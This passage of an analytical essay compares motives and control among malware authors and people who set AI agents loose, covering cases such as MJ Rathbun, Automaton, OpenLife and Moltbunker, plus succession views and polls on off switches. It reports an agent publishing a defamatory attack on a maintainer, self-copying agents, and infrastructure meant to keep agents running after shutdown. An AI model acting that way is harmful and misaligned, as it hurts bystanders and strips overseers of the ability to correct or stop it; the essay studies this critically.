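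In 2017, BrickerBot took the opposite approach and destroyed insecure devices so that nobody could add them to a botnet. Its author, who called himself the Janitor, attacked from machines he controlled, and the damaged devices didn't attack others, so it wasn't a worm. He told the website Bleeping Computer that the Mirai attacks had dismayed him and that he had lost patience with the industry. By the time he retired that December, he claimed to have destroyed more than ten million devices, a number nobody has confirmed. In India, tens of thousands of broadband customers lost their connections when their modems failed. The Janitor could stop the attacks, but he couldn't repair modems he had already wiped, so his control did little for the victims.

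### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Reporters have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it. The payload acted only if it found Siemens controllers connected to particular motor drives running at the speeds used for enrichment. Each infected USB stick would infect at most three machines, and the worm was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

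Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 40% of them outside Iran. American officials told *The New York Times* that the spread was an error. They said a change to the code had let the worm escape on an engineer's laptop, and that the Israelis might be to blame.

The worm's code makes it hard to believe that it spread purely by accident. The earliest version that Symantec found spread only through the project files that engineers use to program the controllers. Later versions had several more ways to spread between Windows machines. Somebody chose to add them, probably because Natanz wasn't connected to the internet and contractors had to carry the worm in. The developers seem to have accepted that it would infect strangers' computers, and relied on the payload to do nothing there. They may still have misjudged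 how far it would spread, which led to its discovery.

NotPetya had far fewer limits. On 27 June 2017 attackers sent it out as an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It spread through company networks using stolen passwords and the same leaked code as WannaCry, and made computers unusable. It displayed a demand for $300, but each victim's identification number was random, so nobody could have used it to work out the key that would unlock the files. The United States and Britain blame Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack.

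Some of this looks like misjudgement, since Russia presumably did not want to hit Rosneft. NotPetya searched for victims only on the networks it was already in, whereas WannaCry scanned the whole internet. The attackers might have expected that to keep NotPetya mostly in Ukraine, and overlooked how many multinational companies had a Ukrainian office on the same network as their other offices.

But the attackers could have been much more careful. ESET researchers found that a backdoor the attackers had earlier hidden in M.E.Doc collected each company's registration number, so the attackers could tell whose network they were in. They could have picked targets, but they sent the update to everyone. They also included no way to undo the damage. At a minimum, they accepted indiscriminate harm to Ukrainian businesses. If they misjudged anything, it was how much harm would spread outside Ukraine.

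### What code cannot show

A message in a program can be false, like any other statement by its author. The most expensive example is NotPetya, which displayed a false ransom demand. TeamPCP's malware included a program that wiped machines in Iran, which looks like the work of a political group or a hostile state. T made a political complaint about Iran to Yalon, then said the wiper was "more for fun". We can't tell from the code alone which of these was the reason.

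Evidence about who wrote a program can be false as well. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea. Kaspersky researchers showed that somebody had forged one of them, and the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. Publishing source code can also make attribution harder. According to SecurityBrief US, the security company NCC Group warned that this happened with Shai-Hulud attacks once anyone could use the worm. If the attribution is wrong, the motive inferred from it probably is too. This matters for WannaCry, because the case for a financial motive depends partly on other crimes by the team that the United States blames for the attack.

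Missing code is also hard to interpret. Slammer had no payload, which could mean that its author was curious, was testing something, or never got round to writing one.

### How much control each motive leads people to keep

Malware authors seem to keep more control when they need something back after the release, such as money. If they only want to see how far a worm will go, or to put a slogan on NASA's screens, the spread alone is enough.

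| Motive | Control over the spread | Control over what the program does or collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | Often little, as with Shai-Hulud; more in botnets and modern ransomware | As much as possible; WannaCry lost it through a bug |
| Curiosity | Little, as with the Morris worm | Little, apart from attempts to track the spread |
| Status | Little, as with Sasser | Little; the author mainly needs people to know it is his |
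| Ideology | From none (WANK) to direct control (BrickerBot) | From a fixed slogan to signed commands (Wifatch) |
| State purposes | Some limits, which Stuxnet and NotPetya both outran | Strict in Stuxnet, almost none in NotPetya |

The table has no row for the wish to do harm because none of these programs clearly came from a private person who wanted damage for its own sake. NotPetya comes closest. Someone with that motive would need to control the program only if they cared who got hurt.

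Profit is the motive with the clearest pattern. People who use malware to make money tend to keep control of it until they no longer need it. TeamPCP and Mirai's creators both published their code after they had made money from it. People motivated by ideology vary most in how much control they keep, perhaps because they disagree about whose machines they are entitled to enter. The White Team wanted to keep looking after the devices it had entered, while Welchia's creator set a date for the worm to remove itself.

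## AI agents set loose on purpose, 2023 to 2026

Most people who have openly let AI agents loose on the internet announced it themselves. The evidence about their motives is therefore mainly their own posts, plus a few activity records and some checks by outsiders.

### ChaosGPT and the experiments of 2024

ChaosGPT was the first case to get wide attention. In April 2023 an anonymous person took Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop, and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The operator switched on its continuous mode, in which the program doesn't ask permission before each step. The agent searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter. Twitter suspended the account within weeks.

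ChaosGPT's operator gave no serious reason for running it. The five goals were instructions to the agent and, like NotPetya's ransom note, are poor evidence of what the people behind it wanted. Someone who wanted to destroy humanity would be unlikely to film the attempt and put it on YouTube, so curiosity and the wish for an audience are more likely motives. ChaosGPT also fails the test for deliberate release, because the operator seems to have been watching and could have closed the program at any time.

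In 2024, experimenters gave agents their own accounts and money. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, trained a language model called Truth Terminal on long conversations between two copies of another model. He gave it an account on X (formerly Twitter) and described the project as a mixture of art and research into how ideas from AI spread. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger issued a cryptocurrency token based on a crude joke the model kept repeating. Such tokens can be traded, and anyone can create one in minutes. Truth Terminal promoted the token, whose total value briefly passed $1 billion. Ayrey gave up little control, since he reviewed the model's posts and looked after its money.

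Outsiders therefore could not easily tell how much of Truth Terminal was really Ayrey. In the same month, two groups tried to build an agent that left no such doubt. They were Nous Research, which trains open-weight models, and Flashbots, which researches Ethereum, a network where people trade cryptocurrency and run programs. Their agent ran inside a sealed processor that generated the passwords to its X account and the key to its wallet, so no human could post in its name. They set it to hand the passwords back after a week. Until then they had no control over what it posted, but whoever ran the machine could still have switched it off.

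Spore.fun also launched in 2024. Its agents run in sealed processors, hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and breed successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that some agents survived and others went extinct, that agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another. Owners usually release these agents for profit, since they can collect whatever an agent makes beyond its costs. An agent that can't pay for its next step freezes without anyone having to shut it down, but anyone can revive it years later by sending it money.

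### MJ Rathbun

The best-documented case began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a minor code change to matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request marked as a good first task and was meant to make the program slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed it because an AI had clearly written it. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice.

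Shambaugh documented the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog. The agent's 1,100-word attack on him drew on research into his background and contained obvious errors. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had given it an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, and told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and keep a blog. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This was an odd choice for a harmless experiment because it made problems harder for anyone else to notice.

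The operator supervised the agent very little and seems to have preferred it that way. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They said they didn't order the attack or read it before it was posted. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account then became inactive.

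A plain-English file set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to support free speech and not to stand down when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contained no instructions to attack anyone. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. They guessed, as quoted in a Hacker News comment, that the file gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

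### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's involvement. He put the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a person was posing as an agent at 5%.

Shambaugh's best evidence against a human impostor is the activity record. In another post on The Shamblog, he shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts also had the usual marks of AI prose, while the operator's statement was rambling, contained spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe. Shambaugh didn't rule out an impostor, because nothing like this had happened before and a study from Tsinghua University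 had estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The activity record is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the attack, because one short message could have ordered it and nobody else has seen the operator's messages. Shambaugh also argues that there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, and that a troll would probably have attacked again instead of having the agent apologise. But the operator is anonymous, might have made up the personality file, and has an interest in playing down their role. Somebody also created a RATHBUN token an hour or two after the story took off, though Shambaugh suspects an unconnected opportunist. His 20% estimate that the operator ordered the attack may be slightly low, since the case for the agent acting alone relies partly on the operator's word.

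If the operator did order the attack, the agent was being used as a tool when it wrote the post. But the operator had still released it deliberately, because they started it, left it running while knowing that it acted without approval, and told it to stop asking. The agent was unsupervised, though the operator could have turned it off at any time.

The Rathbun operator gave curiosity as their motive, and staying anonymous makes status a less likely one. What they did after the attack is harder to excuse. Morris phoned a friend for help on the night his worm got out of hand, when he could no longer stop it himself, whereas the operator could have stopped their agent on any of those six days. Shambaugh thinks they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to end it. If he is right, they were no longer ignorant of the harm but closer to indifferent to it. About a quarter of the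 people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

### Automaton

On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen announced on X that he had made an AI agent that could pay its own way, improve itself and make copies with no human involved. He said it was the first of its kind. Wen holds a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on projects instead of attending university. He called the agent Automaton and named the project behind it Conway, after the Game of Life, John Conway's mathematical game in which simple rules produce complex patterns. Anyone could download the program and start an automaton, which works roughly as follows:

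1. On first starting, the agent creates an Ethereum wallet for itself. Somebody has to put in the first money.
2. It wakes at regular intervals, looks for work and checks its balance.
3. It rents servers and pays for the use of language models in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The seller is Conway Cloud, which doesn't ask who is buying.
4. It cuts its spending when the balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero.
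5. It can rewrite its own code. It can also start a "child" agent, put money in the child's wallet and write its first instructions.

Christopher (2026) pointed out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that none of the parts was new. Wen had combined them around the rule that an agent must earn enough to keep running. AI Explorer's *Automaton* describes some safeguards. The program has three fixed rules on avoiding harm, creating value and being transparent, and it logs changes to its code and limits how fast it can make them. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) argued that only an outside audit could show whether the logs and limits worked.

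Wen described this as the start of "Web 4.0", an internet whose main users would be AI agents. Some would work for people and others entirely for themselves, and he expected agents eventually to outnumber humans. That makes ideology one of his motives. He also argued, as reported in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), that building such agents openly, where people can see how they develop, is safer than building them in secret. But publishing the code only lets people inspect the program, and they can learn little from it about what the running copies are doing. When the interviewer asked which ways of making money were working, Wen was vague, saying that agents with a profitable method had no reason to advertise it.

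Most of what Wen did was publishing rather than release. Other people started many of the automatons, and whether that counts as release depends on whether they kept watching them. But Wen did help pay to run at least some of the agents, which were supposed to earn enough to cover their own costs. He said he was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, that thousands of agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his credit cards.

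### The token and Buterin's objection

Outsiders soon created a CONWAY token. According to The Defiant's *Base AI Tokens Outperform Altcoin Market* (2026), Wen said he would use its trading fees to expand the project. The token's total value rose to $12 million, then fell to $3 million within about a day. Bitquery's *Conway (ConwayResearch) Token on Base*, an undated snapshot of what appears to be the same token, lists a total value of about $141,000.

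Profit may therefore have been one of Wen's motives, but the token is weak evidence for it because he didn't create it and was already paying for servers himself. Status is at least as plausible a motive, since his essay got five million views.

Attention mostly hurt people who made money from malware, but a token's price depends on it. An operator who wants to profit from a token therefore has a reason to make a release sound more dramatic than it is. People who had no part in the release can also profit from it, as those behind the RATHBUN token may have done.

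Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Wen's project on 19 February. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his post, which began "Bro, this is wrong." He mainly argued that agents like these lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, so that people find out later what an AI is doing and have less chance to correct it. He thought the result for now was slop that helped nobody, and that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, releasing such agents would maximise the risk of an irreversible outcome that even Wen would regret.

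Buterin also rejected the claim that the agents were sovereign. According to Cryptorank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he pointed out that they ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could cut them off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that a wallet lets an agent spend money without approval but doesn't stop anyone from shutting down the servers it runs on. Buterin saw this dependence as a flaw because Ethereum exists to free people from having to trust a few large companies, though it is an advantage for anyone worried about recalling an agent.

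Wen replied that this kind of automation was inevitable and called it "democratic input into AI", according to The Defiant. Calling it inevitable doesn't address Buterin's point. He had already granted that AI would advance very fast whatever anyone did, and he wanted people to choose its direction instead of speeding it up.

Nader Dabit, a well-known figure in the crypto industry, gave a better defence, arguing that people had mostly moved crypto forward by releasing something strange before anyone saw why it mattered. That is a good reason to experiment, but it doesn't explain why the agents need the open internet. Christopher wanted more experiments of this kind, but in controlled settings. COAI Research's *Position* described a slower danger from Automaton, that people would gradually lose influence as AI agents took over more of what they do.

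### What the automatons earned

The few available figures for individual agents show poor results. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, describes a user who ran one for 14 days. vmxd doesn't name the program, but the sales pitch quoted in the article matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 running its model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were sales material that nobody had asked for, with names like "Create live proposal batch #265". vmxd thought the engineering was good but that it solved the easy problem of how to spend money. The program had no way to give the agent customers.

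A second agent, on Conway Cloud, had about $7.61 in credit left after more than 230 hours, according to Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article written in the agent's name. That balance doesn't show whether it had earned anything. Two agents are a tiny sample. If Wen was right that the successful ones keep quiet, the public record would also overstate how common failure is, but he offered no evidence of any successes. In April 2026, two months after his announcement, Qu and colleagues still described agents that support and copy themselves as a "near-term possibility".

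An automaton stops when its money runs out, and Conway Cloud or the model's provider could presumably stop it sooner. These agents were designed to run without an operator, but none is known to have become impossible to shut down.

### Six agents in Japan

A research project in Japan shows in more detail how agents fare when they have to support themselves. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that the researchers started in spring 2026 to study artificial life, the attempt to produce lifelike behaviour in machines. The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw. The researchers removed some of its standard instructions, including one against self-preservation, and gave each agent a budget that it would "die" if it used up.

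The first agent, sami, wrote about its finances on a blog. According to samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, it had a budget of $30 a day and earned money from just one job, building a small bot for a client. So people paid about 98% of its running costs. One publishing platform banned its account and another suspended it.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* tells a more exciting version, based on a single thread on X. In this version, the researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, five ran out of money, and sami survived by working as a freelancer. At $30 a day, $600 would have lasted sami only 20 days. The other five may have stopped since the paper's observations ended in June, but the researchers didn't walk away. They created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, made changes the agents requested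 and recorded what they did.

OpenLife doesn't count as a deliberate release because the researchers kept the logs and the budget, even though they let the agents choose what to do each day. They were also cautious about publishing the full code because they worried others could misuse it. The project shows that someone curious about how an agent behaves on the open internet can study it without giving up supervision, although strangers still had to put up with the agents' mass posting.

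### Moltbunker and planned swarms

Moltbunker, which appeared in early 2026, advertised a network of machines on which agents could store encrypted copies of themselves and keep running if their original host shut them down. Customers were to pay in the project's own token. It's more likely that a person built it to sell tokens to OpenClaw users than that agents built it for themselves, as some people on X speculated. It's unclear whether any agent made real use of it. Moltbunker didn't release agents itself, but if it worked as advertised, it would let someone else release an agent that could not then be shut down.

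The AI policy writer Dean Ball reports in *On the Loose*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of agents that nobody controls. Some meant it as a kind of performance art. Others were fanatically committed to the idea that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe.

This evidence is second-hand. Ball doesn't name the people or say whether any of them has gone ahead, and talking about a release is much easier than carrying one out. But it is better than most of the evidence about malware in one way, because these people gave their reasons beforehand, with no court or angry victim to persuade. Performance art would come under status or curiosity. The second reason is an unusual kind of ideology, since someone who thinks software can't be dangerous doesn't expect any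 harm and so doesn't need to be indifferent to it.

### An attacker who kept control

In October 2026, news reports described an attacker who had breached more than 100 companies with the help of AI agents. The breaches probably did more damage than all the other cases here combined. But this wasn't a deliberate release if the attacker chose the targets and could stop the agents, and an attacker who wants money has good reason to keep that control.

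### The cases by motive and control

| Case | Likely motive | Control given up | Deliberate release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Curiosity, status | Approval of each step | No, the operator was watching |
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Curiosity | Little | No |
| Nous Research and Flashbots agent, 2024 | Curiosity | Its account and wallet, for a week | Partly, and only for that week |
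| Spore.fun, from 2024 | Profit | Wallets, and the creation of successors | Probably |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Curiosity | Supervision, but not the off switch | Yes |
| Automaton, 2026 | Wen: ideology, status, perhaps profit. Other operators: unknown | Approval of spending and copying; hosts could still stop it | By operators who stopped watching |
| OpenLife, 2026 | Curiosity | Day-to-day direction | No |
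| Moltbunker, 2026 | Probably profit | None, as it ran no agent of its own | No |
| Planned swarms | Status or curiosity; ideology | Everything, if carried out | Not yet, as far as anyone knows |
| Attacker of October 2026 | Probably profit | Approval of each step | No, if the attacker could stop the agents |

Curiosity is the most common motive in the table, as it was among Gordon's young virus writers. A virus writer usually had to learn to program, and often spent months among other virus writers, before releasing anything. The Rathbun operator needed only a free program and a page of instructions, and may not have written all of the instructions.

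### People missing from the record

We can learn very little from these cases about the people who start agents and tell nobody. Wen said that thousands of automatons were running within days, but almost nothing is known about the people who started them. Some may have wanted income, and others may just have been trying out a new program. We can't infer their motives from the reasons Wen gave for building it.

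Anyone making money from an unsupervised agent has good reason to keep quiet, as Ancheta did with his botnet, so profit is probably a more common motive, relative to curiosity, than the table suggests. None of the ten cases clearly involves someone who wanted to do harm for its own sake, but ten cases are too few to conclude that such people are rare. If a quarter of all cases had that motive, a random sample of ten would still include none about 6% of the time. These ten weren't picked at random, and someone planning harm would be especially unlikely to announce it.

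The agents' poor earnings are also weak evidence of what future agents will earn. The figures come from a few agents in the first half of 2026, and the models available by the end of the year were considerably better.

It is also hard to know how much the agents did by themselves. Wen wanted credit for building agents that needed nobody, so he had reason to exaggerate their independence. The Rathbun operator also had reason to exaggerate, because the more the agent did alone, the less they were to blame. Virus writers who wanted admiration claimed their code as their own work, while those who wanted to avoid blame said it had escaped. An AI agent's operator can say the agent acted by itself for either purpose.

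## What people who want autonomous AI have said and what surveys find

People who release agents have reasons to exaggerate or play down what an agent did by itself. Most people who argue in public for more autonomous AI haven't released anything, so they have no incident to justify. Some of them believe that AI deserves to replace humans, or grieve when an AI is deleted. Hardly any virus writers felt that way about their viruses; they wanted admiration, money or amusement.

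Four positions are easy to confuse. Some people think AI should eventually succeed humanity, some think faster and freer AI development is good in itself, some think AI systems may have interests that deserve protection, and some are attached to a particular model or persona. These views can conflict. When a better model replaces an old one, an accelerationist is glad, but someone attached to the old one may be heartbroken. Most people who hold any of these views do not call for releasing uncontrolled agents.

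### AI as humanity's successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, inheriting our culture instead of our genes. He thought we should feel about being overtaken by them roughly as parents feel when their children outdo them. But he wanted people to keep control at first, and in a later book, *Robot*, he proposed that they hold robot companies on Earth under strict laws and live off the taxes.

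*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) collects similar statements by other prominent people. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation", and that there was beauty in being a tiny part of a universe growing more complex. Richard Sutton, another AI scientist, said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it, although AIs might displace us from existence. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control over AI.

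Sutton explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody runs the whole world, so nobody can hold every researcher back. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to keep going past the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Even if all of this is right, it is only a prediction. Death is inevitable too, and people reasonably put it off. A successor could also be intelligent without doing or feeling anything worthwhile. Daniel Faggella, who writes about succession, accepts much of this objection. He would hand the future only to a "worthy successor" that was conscious and could go on creating new kinds of value. He wants governments to coordinate because he thinks a race would probably produce something worse. By his standard, releasing one of today's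 agents would be reckless.

The belief in succession therefore doesn't imply support for releasing an AI without other people's consent, and none of these statements calls for that. But like indifference, the belief could make someone more willing to release an uncontrolled AI. The main objection to such an AI is that humans might never get control back, and someone who welcomes succession has partly given up that objection.

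### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. He argued that the universe favours structures that capture and use energy well, that life and civilisation are such structures, and that we should help intelligence grow instead of trying to manage it.

Many supporters care more about two practical arguments than about the physics. One is that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, so people will die if it is delayed. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The other is that regulation would leave a few companies and governments in control of AI, which supporters consider more dangerous than having many competing systems.

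Accelerationism's argument from physics can't justify releasing autonomous AI, because a tendency in nature doesn't determine what people should do. The practical arguments are better, but they assume that people can notice and correct mistakes. Vitalik Buterin made this point in criticizing Automaton, a self-funding agent program. Its creator, Sigil Wen, comes closest to putting accelerationism into practice. If progress depends on trial and error, releasing an agent that nobody can recall undermines it, because the agent's errors can't be corrected.

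Accelerationists mostly ask for companies to build faster, for developers to publish their models and for governments to leave both alone. That would give more people access to more powerful tools, but publishing a model is not the same as releasing an agent. Many accelerationists also have a libertarian respect for property, which gives them a reason to object to software that runs on strangers' computers without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the ideology could still lead people to unleash AIs, and they may be right, but they cite no case in which it did.

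### AI systems that may have interests

The argument for AI welfare starts from the fact that nobody knows whether an AI system could have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Some researchers argue that if there is a realistic chance it could, its developers should take precautions, much as people do with animals whose minds they don't fully understand. Some people go further and say that such a system would deserve legal rights or freedom.

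*Digital Minds in 2025* describes how AI welfare went from a niche topic to one that some developers and funders take seriously. Anthropic hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on it, and the company's chief executive publicly mentioned the possibility of "exit rights" for models. These people work through the companies that control the models, much as some animal advocates negotiate with farmers, and none of them is releasing models.

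*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might stop humans from shutting down systems that may already be developing an instinct for self-preservation. This is a strong argument against giving an AI a right to keep running, but a much weaker one against a rule that forbids cruelty.

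Releasing an agent would also be a poor way to look after it, because nobody would be responsible for it if it suffered or ran out of money. If it copied itself, thousands of copies might be in the same position. Someone who was unsure whether agents can suffer would want to be able to check on them and, if necessary, stop them.

Even so, concern for AI interests could justify release without consent more directly than the other beliefs. Someone certain that a company was holding a conscious being captive might think the company's consent didn't matter. Such certainty would be hard to defend, since models learn from human writing and can easily produce a plea for freedom, especially if the operator's instructions encourage one. A plea like that could still persuade some people, as bad evidence has before.

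### Attachment to a model or persona

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

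One objection is that the product itself may have caused users' attachment to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, their devotion isn't evidence that the model deserves to be kept, though their loss is still real. Some also had ordinary complaints, such as losing a tool they had built their work around.

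The protesters overwhelmingly wanted OpenAI to act. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found 27,560 that made a specific demand. Of these, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About 12% made broader claims about the rights or welfare of people or AI. Only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or independent use, which included open weights and running the model on one's own machine. Some of the people behind that 3.5% would have been satisfied if OpenAI had kept old versions itself.

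These percentages are rough because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model at issue, and had not yet checked its sorting of the demands against other coders. But only a large error in the share asking for independence would change the conclusion, and asking a company to publish a model is very different from releasing an agent.

Lai also found few accounts of people moving their companion to another service. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o and that a copy elsewhere would be someone else. Since GPT-4o's weights are stored on OpenAI's servers, these users could not have released the model without stealing it.

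People who are attached to a persona can try to move it to another model. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, that took on mystical personalities in 2025 and formed intense relationships with their users. The users often carried the personas over to other models, and the chatbot often seems to have suggested it. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of the cases led to some kind of project. One common project was writing "spores", collections of text meant to let a persona continue elsewhere.

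A spore works much like the text files that define an OpenClaw agent, so somebody could use one to turn a persona into an agent. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists persuasion, money and "misguided ideology" among the reasons that people might help an agent copy itself. No well-documented release has had this motive. Someone who loved a persona would presumably want to keep talking to it, and would therefore monitor it. They would have released it only if they also gave up the ability to shut it down, perhaps to protect it from the company or from their own family.

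None of the five motives really covers affection for the program itself. The Ivana virus also expressed affection, but for a person.

How a company retires a model may also influence what people ask for. Lai found that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also mentioned rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds up, long notice periods and continued access might keep some grieving users from framing their loss as a question of rights.

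### Surveys on AI rights and control

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run AIMS, the longest series of surveys on this subject. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that over a third of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in the 2023 wave. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) includes results from the next wave, run in late 2024. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no figures from it.

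Three other surveys help fill the gap. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed members of the public and AI researchers in May 2024. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers people who had used AI for emotional support. The most recent is the AI Policy Institute's poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Fieldwork and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
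| 2023, US adults | Legal rights for sentient AI | 37.7% in favour |
| 2023, US adults | Would you consider joining a demonstration? | 35.6% yes |
| May 2024, 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers | Computing rights, such as energy, updates and self-development, for an AI you were confident had subjective experience | 49% of the public and 35% of researchers agreed |
| Nov–Dec 2024, 1,099 US adults | A ban on developing sentient AI | 66% in favour |
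| Nov–Dec 2024, 1,099 US adults | Do sentient robots or AIs already exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| September 2025, 353 US adults who had used AI for emotional support | Which view of legal rights for advanced AI is closest to yours? | 38% limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 34% none, 8% eventually similar to humans', 20% not sure |
| June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | Whether people should always be able to switch off the strongest AI systems | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed |

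Someone can consistently support both rights for sentient AI and a ban on building it, because believing that a sentient AI would deserve rights is a good reason not to want anybody to build one. Most of the rights questions were about a hypothetical sentient AI, so the answers are weak evidence of how people think we should treat ChatGPT.

None of these questions was about releasing an agent. The closest were about autonomy, for which Dreksler and colleagues found little support. Even for an AI with subjective experience, both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and computing rights. Both gave much more support to holding such an AI responsible for its actions.

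The off-switch result probably overstates how firmly people hold that view. Respondents tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and this one came without a counterargument or any explanation of how the switch would work. Still, an 80-point lead is too large for these effects to explain fully. Agreement was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, though still a large majority at 74%. The lower figure is worth watching because most of the malware authors who told their stories were young.

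Results also depend on where respondents are recruited. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of a second group, recruited through the online platform Prolific, and only 57% supported the ban. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. The poll of people who used AI for emotional support gives only very rough estimates, because it had 353 respondents and a margin of error of almost seven points.

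### From an opinion to a release

Before releasing an agent, a person who supports AI rights has to believe that some existing system qualifies for those rights, that release would help it, and that helping it matters more than what might happen to everyone else. He also needs the means to release it and has to go through with it. Many people will not hold the first belief, since only 17% of US adults thought in late 2024 that sentient AI existed.

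Saying that one would consider joining a demonstration for AI is much easier than joining one. If 35.6% of American adults really would consider it, as answers to the demonstration question suggest, that would be tens of millions of people. Yet the #keep4o posts in Wu's collection came from only 6,270 accounts worldwide, although posting is easier than marching and many of these people were losing something they loved. The comparison is crude because the causes differ.

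People can also do things they disapprove of. Most of Gordon's virus writers might have seemed harmless in an opinion survey, given what they said about destructive code. And someone who releases an agent out of curiosity, as the operator of MJ Rathbun apparently did, may have no view about AI rights or the future of humanity.

Surveys are better at predicting how the public would react to a release than who would carry one out. They suggest that a law requiring an off switch would be popular, and that someone who released an agent for the agent's own sake would find some sympathy but little support for leaving it impossible to stop. They can't measure how many people would release one. If one person in a million were willing, a poll of a thousand would almost certainly miss them, and a few careless answers would outnumber any real one.

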